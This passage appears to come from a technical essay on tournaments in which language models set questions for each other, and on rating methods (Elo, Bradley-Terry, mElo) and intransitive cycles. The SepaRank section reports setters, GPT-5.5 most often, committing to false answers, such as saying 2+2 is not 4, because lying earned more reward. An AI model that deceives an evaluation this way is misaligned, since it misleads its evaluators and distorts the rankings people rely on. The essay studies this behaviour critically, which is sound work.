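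Even if the fresh copy answers correctly, the question may be hard for other models for reasons other than ability. The copy has the same memory as the original, so it will recognise an obscure constant that other models never learned. It may also have the same habits, and guess a "random" number because it would have picked that number itself. Henniger and Poesia found that solvers were no better at puzzles from their own lab's models (odds ratio 1.03), which suggests that knowledge shared within a lab decides few rounds. But a model has more in common with its own copy than with other models from its lab, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage for the copy.

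Re-solving also can't detect failures unrelated to the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 once found the solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro intended but lost the point because it put the solution in formatting marks.

### SepaRank and rewards for disagreement

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, wanted a game that removes the incentive to ask about private information and needs no judge. In their protocol, SepaRank, the setter asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer c, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each solver i reports a probability p_i that the committed answer is yes. The setter earns the variance of these reports:

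V = (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)², where p̄ is their average

Each solver receives a penalty called the Brier score, (p_i − c)². If a solver believes the chance of a yes is q and reports p, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so solvers do best by reporting what they believe.

Suppose the setter asks whether its secret number is odd. A sensible solver has no idea and reports 0.5. If every solver does this, the variance of their reports is zero and the setter earns nothing. A trapdoor question should fail in the same way. If nobody can factor N, and the question is whether its smaller prime factor ends in 3, every solver should report about 0.25. If one solver can factor N, its report will differ from the others, and the setter earns something for exposing a real difference. A question that everyone finds easy also earns nothing.

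The argument relies on solvers recognizing when they don't know the answer. If four solvers report 0.5 and an overconfident one reports 1, the secret-number question earns 0.04, out of a maximum of 0.24 for five solvers. Some models are this overconfident. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side of 0.5 for 40% of questions, and its average penalty was 0.388, while always reporting 0.5 would have guaranteed a penalty of 0.25.

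Han and colleagues tested SepaRank on 11 models from five providers, at the lowest reasoning setting and without tools. The models played ten games of 20 rounds in which they set questions by writing short Python programs that output 0 or 1, and ten more in which they wrote questions in ordinary language. Every model set one question per round, and five of the others answered it. Setting and solving scores were each standardised against the rest of the field and counted equally. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. The program games separated the models more clearly, with significant gaps between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 and between GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.7-Max, which came third.

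However, the protocol rewards lying, because solvers predict the setter's committed answer, which doesn't have to be true. One model set the question of whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". If three solvers report 1 on such a question and two report 0.5 in case it is a trick, the setter scores 0.06. If the setter had committed to "yes" and every solver had reported 1, it would have scored nothing. The lie also helps the setter by giving the maximum penalty of 1 to each solver that reported 1, since those solvers are its rivals.

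In the program games, organisers can run the code to see which commitments were false. Setters committed honestly 87% of the time, but the false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as the honest ones. GPT-5.5, the overall winner, was the least honest setter and alternated true and false commitments on the same template. Claude Opus 4.8 committed honestly 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. It finished lower than expected, mainly because of its setting score. The ratings therefore depend partly on a model's willingness to mislead, and the published results don't show how much of GPT-5.5's lead came from this.

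Solvers could in principle learn to distrust a setter who lies. In a follow-up test that identified each question's setter, Qwen 3.7-Max noticed one setter's false answer about 2 + 2 and reported 0.5 from then on. If every solver did the same, that setter would earn nothing. The main games didn't identify the current question's setter, which makes it harder for setters to develop reputations, and honesty didn't change over the 20 rounds.

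Distrust causes a further problem because solvers start to study the setter instead of the question. GPT-5.5 worked out that a setter called Judy was asking whether "your player name" was on a list and committing to the answer that was true for Judy. Kimi K2.7 predicted one setter's answers about the current year from that setter's earlier commitments. Han and colleagues think the game should partly measure how well models understand other agents. But this is a different skill from answering the question, and a single rating can't show which of the two a model is using.

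A setter could also inflate the spread by joining many easy questions into one. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each part and another is 90% sure. They differ by 9 percentage points on one part, but if the question asks whether all 20 parts are true, their probabilities are 82% and 12%. Han and colleagues argue that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, and they didn't see any model try it.

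### SKATE and questions the setter must answer

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) removes the setter's committed answer. The setter writes Python code, and every model, including the setter, has to predict its output. Running the code gives the correct answer, so the setter can't lie about it. The setter also gains no advantage over its opponents by writing a calculation that no model can follow.

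The setter writes a multiple-choice question with nine wrong options, and each time a model answers, it sees the right option and three of the wrong ones in random order. This repeats until the standard error of the model's success rate is below 0.05, which takes about 100 tries if the model is right half the time and 36 if it is right 90% of the time. A setter has three attempts per round to produce a valid question that a text-comparison program rates as different enough from the setter's earlier ones. This rule limits how far a setter can exploit one narrow kind of question, but it might not have stopped Fior, whose problems differed mainly in their wording.

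The ratings use TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that gives each model an average skill and an uncertainty. Every model starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. On each question, the model with the higher success rate beats the other, unless the two rates are within 0.05 of each other, which counts as a draw. Writing a hard question doesn't directly raise a model's rating, so a model gains from its own question only if it answers it better than its rivals do. After 50 rounds, the ratings were 30.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 25.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 24.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 24.1 for GPT-4o, 21.8 for Claude Haiku 3 and 21.7 for Claude Haiku 3.5.

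Haiku 3.5's results show why this scoring rule matters. Gould and colleagues also measured "asking skill", or how often the other models failed a setter's questions, and Haiku 3.5 was relatively better at asking than at answering. But it answered none of its own questions correctly more than 55% of the time. A game that rewarded difficulty alone would have given it credit for questions it couldn't reliably answer.

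Gould and colleagues also report that models write questions that suit themselves. They kept only the questions on which the setter scored above 55%, and found that four of the six models then had their biggest advantage over the others on their own questions. Sonnet 3.5 came close, and Haiku 3.5 had no questions left. But the filter alone could produce this result. Suppose two models each score 90% on half of all questions and 10% on the rest, and a model's score on a question is unrelated to who wrote it or to how the other model scores on it. After the filter, the setter averages 90% on its remaining questions and its rival averages 50%, even though neither model tailored its questions. The experiment shows that a setter can gain an advantage by discarding questions it can't answer, but not that it can predict where it will have an advantage.

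The evidence that weak models can rank strong ones is better. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haikus) set questions for one another about what code prints, and then Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 answered the same questions. The ratings clearly separated the two Sonnets, and the order hardly changed when they also set questions. A weak model can set a question it can't answer itself because running the code gives the answer. In *The Token Games*, a model that did this would often forfeit. But the test added only two models, and Sonnet 4 was well ahead of every other model in the pool. Predicting what code prints is also a narrow task, and it measures nothing if a model can run the code.

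### Two tests of question-writing called BenchBench

In *Introducing BenchBench*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the setter must write a whole benchmark that is practically solvable but that the best models fail. Models that don't manage this see their failures and try again. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, with a task called Reimbursement Forensics, in which the solver reads a packet of travel expenses that includes voided receipts and duplicates, and gives the total reimbursement in cents. The other models wrote benchmarks that were too easy or couldn't be solved. GPT-5.5's weaker tasks relied on exact formats or hidden labels, which are another form of private information. The post reports no scores or attempt counts, so it illustrates these failures but gives little evidence about how the models rank.

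In an unrelated project also called *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 16,669 questions in computing, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks and a model judging quality removed about 11% of them. Among the six models that wrote questions in every area, the share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, the extent to which the models that get a question right also do well on the other questions. Setters with more broken questions tended to have lower discrimination on the questions that passed, with a correlation of −0.62. They infer that many sets of questions look hard because they are invalid or ambiguous. That may well be true, but the correlation has only six data points. Without GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures, it weakens to about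 −0.15.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers everything:

| Remedy | No answer, or a wrong one | Private information | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the setter's answer through a program | Stops it | Stops it unless a hash hides the secret | No effect |
| Cap the credit for questions nobody solves | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain |
| Make the setter re-solve without notes | Catches some cases | Stops it unless the setter can guess its own choice | Stops it unless the setter has memorised the answer |
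| Limit the computation a question may need | No effect | No effect | Limits its size |
| Reward spread in solvers' confidence | Can reward false answers | Stops it if solvers are well calibrated | Stops it if solvers are well calibrated |

A cap on credit suits games like MathDuels, in which the whole pool attempts each problem. In *The Token Games*, only one opponent sees a puzzle during the duel, so the duel doesn't show whether a puzzle that stumped that opponent would stump every model. A cap also penalises the best possible question, one that is fair but just beyond every current model.

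Limits on computation work best when they apply to the question. SepaRank requires programs to finish within two seconds of processor time. A program that takes ten billion steps to factor a 40-digit product would exceed that limit, so the limit excludes the largest trapdoors. Smaller trapdoors are still possible, because a program can do far more arithmetic in two seconds than a model can do unaided.

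Having the setter solve its own question again from scratch is probably the most useful addition to a program check, provided that this happens before the question counts and the setter gets several tries. A setter with a 30% chance of solving its own hard puzzle on each try will succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time, but it will practically never solve a true trapdoor. However, the game can then no longer credit a setter for a fair question that it could write but not solve, and such questions let weak models rank strong ones in SKATE.

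Even when setters are honest, rewarding spread can reward ambiguous questions, because solvers can disagree about them. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a score for questions that skilled people answer and computers don't, and uses disagreement among the most skilled people to detect badly written questions. SepaRank would reward the same disagreement. Rewarding discrimination would fit the aim better, since setters would be rewarded only when the stronger solvers are the ones who get the question right. But the organisers would need to know which solvers are stronger before they could score the questions, and that assumes the solvers have a consistent order.

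## How cycles arise and how to test for them

Solvers may not have a consistent order, because the better of two models can depend on which model wrote the questions. If that dependence is strong enough, the results form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### A cycle from specialised topics

Suppose three models each ask questions only in their own field. Each is good at its own field and one other, and bad at the third. The table shows how often each model fails the others' questions, all of which are valid.

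| Setter | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ciphers) | – | 60% | 20% |
| B (algebra) | 20% | – | 60% |
| C (geometry) | 60% | 20% | – |

If A and B exchange one question each, A wins when it stumps B and solves B's question, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. B wins with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and they draw with probability 0.44. With draws worth half a point, A's expected score is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. B has the same expected score against C, and C has it against A. All three therefore have the same total, so Bradley-Terry rates them equal and predicts a score of 0.50 for every game. The log-odds for a score of 0.70 are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847, and summing around the cycle gives a curl of 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, whereas Bradley-Terry requires a curl of zero.

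Separate ratings for setting and solving don't help. Every model stumps its opponents 40% of the time on average and fails 40% of their questions, so all three models have the same setter rating and the same solver rating. Two unrelated skills give a consistent order only if each setter's questions are equally suited to every opponent, which isn't the case here.

Longer duels magnify the effect. If A and B set each other seven questions, as in *The Token Games*, A leads by 2.8 points on average and its expected score rises to about 94%, while Bradley-Terry still predicts 50%.

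This can happen in a real pool only if setters specialise and solvers have different weaknesses. Both are true to some extent in *The Token Games*. Henniger and Poesia found that 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles involved manipulating bits, while 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's involved number theory. Only GPT-5.5 wrote puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote any about lambda calculus.

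The solvers' weak spots show up in the results of the models that attempted all the valid puzzles after the tournament. GPT-5.4 nano solved 81% overall, and Qwen3.8 27B solved 77%. GPT-5.4 nano led by 87% to 64% on the puzzles by GPT-5.5 at low effort, but Qwen led by 72% to 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Changing the setter therefore changed which solver was better. A cycle also requires the models to be close in overall strength, so this reversal alone doesn't establish one. No speciality would get GPT-4o past GPT-5.4, for example. Any topic cycles in *The Token Games* are probably in the middle of the table.

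Organisers can prevent most topic cycles by fixing the mix of topics. Suppose A, B and C each had to set a third of their questions in each field, and each model failed 20% of questions in its two good fields and 60% in its bad one, whoever set them. Each model would then fail a third of the others' questions, and the equal ratings would be correct. MathDuels does something similar by spreading each model's problems evenly over six areas of mathematics. With a fixed mix, however, a model can no longer show skill by choosing a good topic.

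### A cycle from forfeits

Wrong answer keys can produce a cycle even if no model has a special field. Let v(A) be the share of A's questions that are valid. Suppose B fails a valid question from A with probability h(A) − s(B), where h is how hard a model's questions are and s is how well it solves. (Using a plain difference instead of the logistic curve keeps the algebra short.) Under the rules of *The Token Games*, A scores when B fails a valid question or forfeits, so in an exchange of one question each, A expects

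v(A)[h(A) − s(B)] + [1 − v(B)]

points. Swapping the letters gives B's expected points, and subtracting them from A's gives the expected margin:

v(A)(1 + h(A)) − v(B)(1 + h(B)) + v(B)s(A) − v(A)s(B)

The terms v(A)(1 + h(A)) and v(B)(1 + h(B)) each depend on only one model, so their difference is a number for A minus a number for B, as a rating requires. The terms v(B)s(A) and v(A)s(B) each depend on both models. A's solving skill adds to its score only when B's question is valid, so the same skill adds more against a careful setter than against a careless one.

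No pair of ratings can replace these mixed terms, because rating differences always cancel around a loop, with (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0, while the mixed terms generally don't. If we plot each model as a point with s on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the mixed terms around the loop add up to twice the area of the triangle joining the three points, up to sign. This total is zero only if the points lie on a straight line, as they do when all three models have the same share of valid questions or solve equally well.

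These invented models form a cycle:

| Model | Valid share v | Solving skill s | Difficulty h | v(1 + h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.235 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.642 | 0.985 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1.200 |

A sets easy questions and rarely forfeits. B and C forfeit 40% of the time, but B solves well and C's valid questions are very hard. The margins are:

- A against B: 1.235 − 0.985 + 0.60 × 0 − 0.95 × 0.30 = −0.035, so B wins.
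- B against C: 0.985 − 1.200 + 0.60 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0 = −0.035, so C wins.
- C against A: 1.200 − 1.235 + 0 − 0 = −0.035, so A wins.

B beats A because it solves every valid question A sets, and nearly all of A's questions are valid. C sets fewer valid questions, so B's solving skill counts for less against it, and C wins because its questions are harder. A beats C because it forfeits less.

The margins of the three pairings add up to 0.105 points, which is twice the area of the triangle, whose sides along the axes are 0.30 and 0.35. Over a 14-round duel, each favourite would score only about 53% or 54%.

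Real forfeit rates can produce triangles of about this size. In *The Token Games*, the results of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.5 at low effort give a loop total of about 0.10 points per exchange. But Haiku's points balance over the whole tournament was more than 0.25 points per exchange better than either of the other two models', so the mixed terms could hardly create a cycle among them. Forfeits probably distort the ratings more often than they reverse a result.

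Removing the penalty for a forfeit doesn't solve the problem. If an invalid question scores nothing for either side, the rating terms become v(A)h(A) − v(B)h(B), but the mixed terms stay the same. The mixed terms become an ordinary rating difference if every setter must replace invalid questions until it has supplied a fixed number of valid ones. Fitting ratings to individual attempts at valid questions, as Xu and colleagues do, also avoids the problem, because the number of valid questions each setter supplied no longer matters.

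### Separating the ratings from the cycles

The topic cycle had a curl of 2.54 and no differences in rating. Most pools are a mixture. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, separate the two using combinatorial Hodge theory, which earlier researchers had already applied to ranking. Write L_ij for the log-odds that i beats j, so that L_ji = −L_ij. In this notation, the curl of a loop is

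L_ij + L_jk + L_ki

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly if, and only if, the curl is zero for every three players. One direction is easy. If L_ij = r_i − r_j, the ratings cancel around the loop. For the other direction, give each player its average log-odds against the n players in the pool, counting zero against itself:

r_i = (1/n) Σ_k L_ik

Then r_i − r_j is the average of L_ik + L_kj over k. If every curl is zero, L_ik + L_kj equals L_ij for every k, so r_i − r_j equals L_ij and the ratings fit perfectly.

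When some curls aren't zero, these averages still define a rating part, r_i − r_j. Whatever is left of L_ij is the cyclic part, which equals the sum of the curls of all the loops through i and j, divided by n. Every table of log-odds splits in this way, and the split is unique. Here it is for the transitive pool from the introduction, in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%:

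| Pairing | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.992 | 0.394 |
| B over C | 0.201 | −0.193 | 0.394 |
| A over C | 0.405 | 0.799 | −0.394 |

The rating part puts C above B, and only the cyclic part makes B the favourite against C. The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because this pool has a cyclic part but no cycle. The averages put C 34 Elo points above B, while the usual Bradley-Terry fit puts it 24 above, because Bradley-Terry matches each player's total score instead of its average log-odds.

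Most of the cyclic part computed from a real tournament could be noise. According to Hamilton and colleagues, for m players the rating part has m − 1 independent quantities and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. In a pool of 18 models, that is 17 for the ratings and 136 for the cycles. Random luck in the results spreads over all 153, so even a perfectly additive pool would seem to have a large cyclic part after a few games. One-sided pairings are also a problem, because a model that wins every game against another has infinite log-odds.

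Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose a model with fewer parameters, called multidimensional Elo or mElo. In its simplest version, each player has a rating r and two extra numbers, x and y:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

If all the x's and y's are zero, this is ordinary Elo. For the topic cycle, the three ratings are equal, and the points (x, y) are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99. The extra term is then 0.847 for every favourite, so mElo predicts the correct score of 0.70. Larger versions add more pairs of numbers to handle pools with several unrelated cycles.

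The extra term has the same form as v(B)s(A) − v(A)s(B) in the forfeit calculation, with s in place of x and v in place of y. The match isn't exact, because the forfeit formula gives points and mElo works in log-odds, but it means that one extra pair of numbers can pick up at least one realistic cause of cycles. The fitted numbers aren't labelled, so an organiser who finds that mElo predicts better still has to work out whether topics, forfeits or something else is responsible.

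*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes this easier by using measured features of the players to account for some of the cyclic part. In question-setting games, these features could include a model's forfeit rate or the share of its puzzles that are about cryptography.

### Wrong orders without a cycle

Elo can get the order wrong without a cycle in other pools besides the one in the introduction. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player pools in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. If γ is a little over a half and δ is close to 1, Elo ranks player 2 first, even though player 1 is favored against both of the others.

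When everyone plays equally often, the ranking depends only on total scores. Player 1 scores 2γ and player 2 scores (1 − γ) + δ, so player 2 is wrongly ranked above player 1 exactly when γ < (1 + δ)/3. If player 2 always beats player 3, player 1 needs to win more than two-thirds of its games to come first.

The same three win rates can be harmless or harmful, depending on which pair of players has which rate. The left-hand pool in the table below comes from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). In it, K wins 90% of its games against M, and the other two rates are 55% and 52%. The right-hand pool swaps the 90% and 52% rates, so against M, L wins 90% of its games and K wins only 52%. The true order is K, L, M in both pools.

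| Pairing | K dominates M: actual | Bradley-Terry | L dominates M: actual | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K over L | 55% | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| L over M | 52% | 64% | 90% | 75% |
| K over M | 90% | 78% | 52% | 67% |

When K dominates M, every prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, but the order is right. When L dominates M, the predictions are off by 15 percentage points, and L finishes 70 Elo points above K even though K beats L 55% of the time. L ranks higher because its total score is 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, while K's is 0.55 + 0.52 = 1.07.

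Ranking L first is right if the rating is meant to show which model does best against the whole pool, but wrong as a prediction of who would win a match between K and L. Organisers who publish a single rating usually invite readers to use it for both purposes.

The two pools differ in whether they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a higher-ranked player to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. K meets this requirement when K dominates M, but not when L dominates M. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show that if the condition holds and opponents are drawn evenly from the pool, Elo recovers the true order given enough games, even without additivity.

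The guarantee fails if the schedule is uneven. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players that meets the condition, in which player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 loses 99% of its games against player 1, the strongest, and wins 70% against player 4. Bradley-Terry rates player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2. After 10,000 simulated games, the intervals for the two ratings are narrow and far apart, so a reader would have good reason to trust the wrong order.

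This matters for the future of *The Token Games*, where every model has so far played every other equally often. Henniger and Poesia expect this to become infeasible as they add models, and suggest fitting ratings to a sparse subset of duels. That would save money, but without an even schedule, a new model's rating could depend heavily on which opponents it drew.

Bertrand and colleagues' own remedy is to give each player two numbers, u and v, and to predict

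P(i beats j) = σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

They call this a disc game. (The v here is unrelated to valid questions.) If every v is positive, the expression inside σ can be rewritten as v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j). The ratio u/v then works as a rating, with the higher-rated player as the favourite, and v controls how decisive a player's games are. A player with a small v, like K in the right-hand pool, has close games against everyone. The model can fit all three of K, L and M's win rates in that pool exactly and still rank K first. Bertrand and colleagues also prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either completely transitive or contains a cycle through all the players, so we can tell from the fitted numbers which kind of pool it is.

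*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives some evidence that language models violate strong stochastic transitivity when they choose between pairs of options, including in moral dilemmas. Violations were common in every model and dataset, and neither random noise around one ranking nor biases from the order and labelling of the options could explain them. These results concern preferences rather than abilities, so they don't show that question-setting results would behave in the same way. They are more relevant to games in which a language model judges the answers, since a judge with several conflicting standards could produce cycles in the results even if the players' abilities contain none.

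### Testing on results the fit has not used

Almost any pool will show some curl by luck, so a more useful test is whether allowing for cycles improves predictions. An organiser can hold back some of the results, fit several models to the rest, and see which one best predicts the held-out results. A standard measure of error for a single game is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result. For the topic cycle, with each game treated as a win or a loss, Bradley-Terry's average log loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, while a model that gives the favourite its true chance of 0.70 averages 0.611.

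Three models are worth comparing:

- **Bradley-Terry**, with one rating per player.
- **A two-role model**, with a setting skill, a solving skill and a forfeit rate for each player, from which the organiser works out the chance of winning a duel.
- **mElo**, with a rating and at least one extra pair of numbers.

If the two-role model predicts better than Bradley-Terry and mElo doesn't improve on it, the problem is how roles and forfeits are scored, and publishing the numbers for each separately will fix it. The two-role model can't fit the topic cycle because it gives A, B and C identical numbers. So if mElo also predicts better than the two-role model, some setters are probably suited to particular opponents. If Bradley-Terry predicts as well as either of the others, one rating per model is a fair summary, provided the tournament was large enough to reveal a difference.

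The choice of held-out results affects whether the test can detect real cycles. Holding back whole pairings is a demanding test, because the model must predict a match between two players without any results between them. But it can miss real cycles. If A, B and C are unlike anything else in the pool, their other results may not indicate how A would do against B. Holding back repeat duels between pairs that have already met avoids this problem. *The Token Games* played every ordered pairing three times, so an organiser could fit the models to two of the repetitions and predict the third, then rotate.

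All rounds from one duel should go in either the fitting data or the held-out data, because setters adjust their puzzles as the duel goes on. Opponents solved 594 of the puzzles set in the first round of a duel and 490 of those set in the last, and the drop came from more failures and more forfeits. If a duel's rounds were split between the two sets, a fitted model could seem to predict well just by learning how that duel was going.

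### How many games a test needs

Suppose three models form a cycle in which the favourite scores 0.70 per game, and treat each game as a win or a loss. With n games per pair, the standard error of one estimated log-odds is about 1/√(n × 0.7 × 0.3). The curl adds three independent estimates, so its standard error is √3 times as large. Dividing the curl by its standard error gives z, the usual measure of how clearly a result stands out from noise:

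z = 2.54 / √(3/(0.21n))

*The Token Games* uses six duels per pair, so this value is about 1.65, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 40 games per pair, it is about 4.25.

| Games per pair | Expected z | Chance of detecting one loop chosen in advance | Chance when testing all 816 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.65 | 38% | under 1% |
| 18 | 2.85 | 81% | 12% |
| 40 | 4.25 | 99% | 60% |

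The table includes the last column because 18 models form 816 loops of three. At the conventional threshold, about 41 of those would look significant even if every true curl were zero. The stricter threshold that corrects for this, about 4.0, makes it hard to detect a particular cycle without knowing in advance which loop to test. A comparison on held-out results partly avoids this problem because it combines evidence from the whole pool before testing.

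A better solution is to use the individual questions. In *The Token Games*, each model set 42 puzzles for each opponent, and a duel's final result discards most of the information in them. In the topic cycle, where setters stump one opponent 60% of the time and the other 20%, the favourites' leads add up to 1.2 points per exchange around the loop. With 42 exchanges per pair, the standard error of that total is about 0.17, so z is about 7. The true figure would be somewhat lower because puzzles in the same duel aren't independent, but a cycle of this size should be easy to detect. The forfeit cycle has margins of only 0.035, so detecting it reliably would take several hundred duels per pair.

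### What studies have reported so far

No question-setting tournament appears to have published a test like this. Henniger and Poesia report that their results repeat well, but cycles can repeat too. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively will produce the same cycle every time. Henniger and Poesia come closest to such a test in their check for a same-lab advantage. They used a two-role model, with an effect for each setter and each solver, and added one interaction for the same-lab advantage, which was negligible. Many other interactions are possible, including the topic effects visible in the solve rates for different setters.

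Xu and colleagues fit parameters for solvers and problems but don't report whether particular solvers do unexpectedly badly on particular authors' problems. Their data would allow this check, with around 30 problems for each author-solver pair, although every solver answered about 39% of the valid problems correctly, and those problems don't help distinguish the models. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* ranks models by total score against groups of solvers. Total scores can always be put in order, so the ranking can't reveal cycles between pairs of models. The post also suggests a version that would need a test for cycles, in which two setters compete to produce the wider spread of answers and the winner gains Elo points.

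The best evidence on how much a misfit matters comes from other kinds of games. Tang and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, the card game Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two language models. They used half of each dataset to construct extra predictors, then checked whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half, which they should not do if Bradley-Terry is correct. They rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets. For Chatbot Arena, they detected no misfit with their first set of predictors, but they did with a second set, similar to mElo's extra term.

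Yet Elo often predicted the next game better than models that allow for cycles. On 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, the average log loss was 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for a version of mElo and 0.6619 for a table with a separate win rate for each pair. So the departure from Bradley-Terry was statistically clear but too small to help prediction. In Hearthstone, where the players were 27 types of deck, mElo did better than Elo, with a log loss of 0.6847 compared with 0.6898.

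Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. A rating model can predict badly because it has the wrong form or is still learning its parameters, and models with more parameters take longer to learn. In their datasets, the more flexible models tended to struggle with fewer than about 1,000 games per player in the pool. *The Token Games* has only 51 duels per player, although its pool of 18 language models also has far fewer pairings to learn than the pools of thousands in most of their data. If mElo failed to beat Elo on the duels, that alone would be weak evidence against cycles.

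A published test should report the improvement in log loss, its uncertainty, and the smallest cycle the tournament could have detected. For *The Token Games*, this wouldn't require new duels, because Henniger and Poesia have made all 918 public.

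## What game-playing agents show about transitivity

Go, chess and StarCraft have much longer records of play than question-setting tournaments do, and researchers have searched those records for cycles. They found most cycles among mid-level players and few near the top. But an opponent trained to attack one strong player can create a cycle at the very top. A question-setter is in a similar position to that opponent because it designs the problem the other side has to solve.

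### Two versions of AlphaGo and an older program

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had three main parts. A policy network suggested moves, a value network estimated who was winning, and rollouts quickly played positions out to the end. Its developers tested versions with some of these parts switched off. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) looked for cycles in the results and found none among the AlphaGo versions alone. The full program scored 99% against the version without rollouts and 95% against the version without the value network.

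Adding Zen, an older commercial program, to two of the weaker versions produced a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo and mElo, the extension of Elo that allows for cycles, to eight programs. They give both models' predictions alongside the win rates.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
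| Zen over value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The policy-network version has the highest total score of the three because it won every game against Zen, so Elo rates it above the value-network version, which usually beats it.

Tuyls and colleagues found the cycle using replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. Imagine a large population of players, each using one of the three programs. If x_i is the share using program i, f_i is that program's expected score against the whole population, and f̄ is the population's average score, the share changes at the rate

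x_i (f_i − f̄)

A program's share of the population grows when it does better than average. If one program beats all the others, its share rises to 100%. Here, the policy-network version gains share when Zen is common, the value-network version gains when the policy-network version is common, and Zen gains when the value-network version is common, so the shares keep cycling.

The least certain result in the cycle is Zen's 60% score against the value-network version. Tuyls and colleagues give game counts for some pairings, which had between 63 and 133 games. If Zen's pairing had a similar number, its score was between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors above an even result, so the cycle is likely but not certain. The cycle did not affect first place, since the full AlphaGo beat every other program.

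### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for how much players of that strength beat each other in cycles. The middle is wide because there are many ways to be fairly good at a game like chess, and some of them counter others. The top is narrow because the best players have few weaknesses for any one style to exploit. The bottom is narrow too, because few strategies lose to everything.

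To test this, they built about 1,000 agents for each game from standard search programs. They varied how far ahead the programs looked, to get a range of strengths, and changed the random seed, to get different players of similar strength. They also included agents that tried to lose. Then they filled in a table of results for every pair and measured the cycling using a method they call Nash clustering:

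1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a random mixture of players that no single player can beat on average.
2. Put every player that appears in the mixture into the first cluster and remove those players from the table.
3. Repeat with the players that are left until none remain.

If the results are transitive and have no ties, the best player beats everyone, so each cluster contains one player. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster because the equilibrium uses each a third of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, so the clusters are ordered by strength, and their size measures cycling.

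In all nine real games studied, the clusters were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends. One was StarCraft II, with players taken from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

Part of the bulge may come from how Czarnecki and colleagues made the agents. An agent with a fixed seed always plays the same way, so two equally strong agents always get the same result against each other, and that result is little more than a coin toss. Three players whose results are coin tosses form a cycle a quarter of the time, so clusters tend to be larger at levels with more agents of similar strength. Czarnecki and colleagues say their sampling may not cover all strategies evenly. Cycles from fixed seeds should matter less for language models, whose results usually average over many games with different random choices.

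They also prove that very long cycles must exist in games with many moves. Suppose each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number, then looks up both numbers in a shared list of who should win, and plays accordingly. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every player. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such players, and Go allows at least 2^1000. Nobody would enter players like these in a tournament, so the theorem shows that cycles are possible, but not how many a real pool contains.

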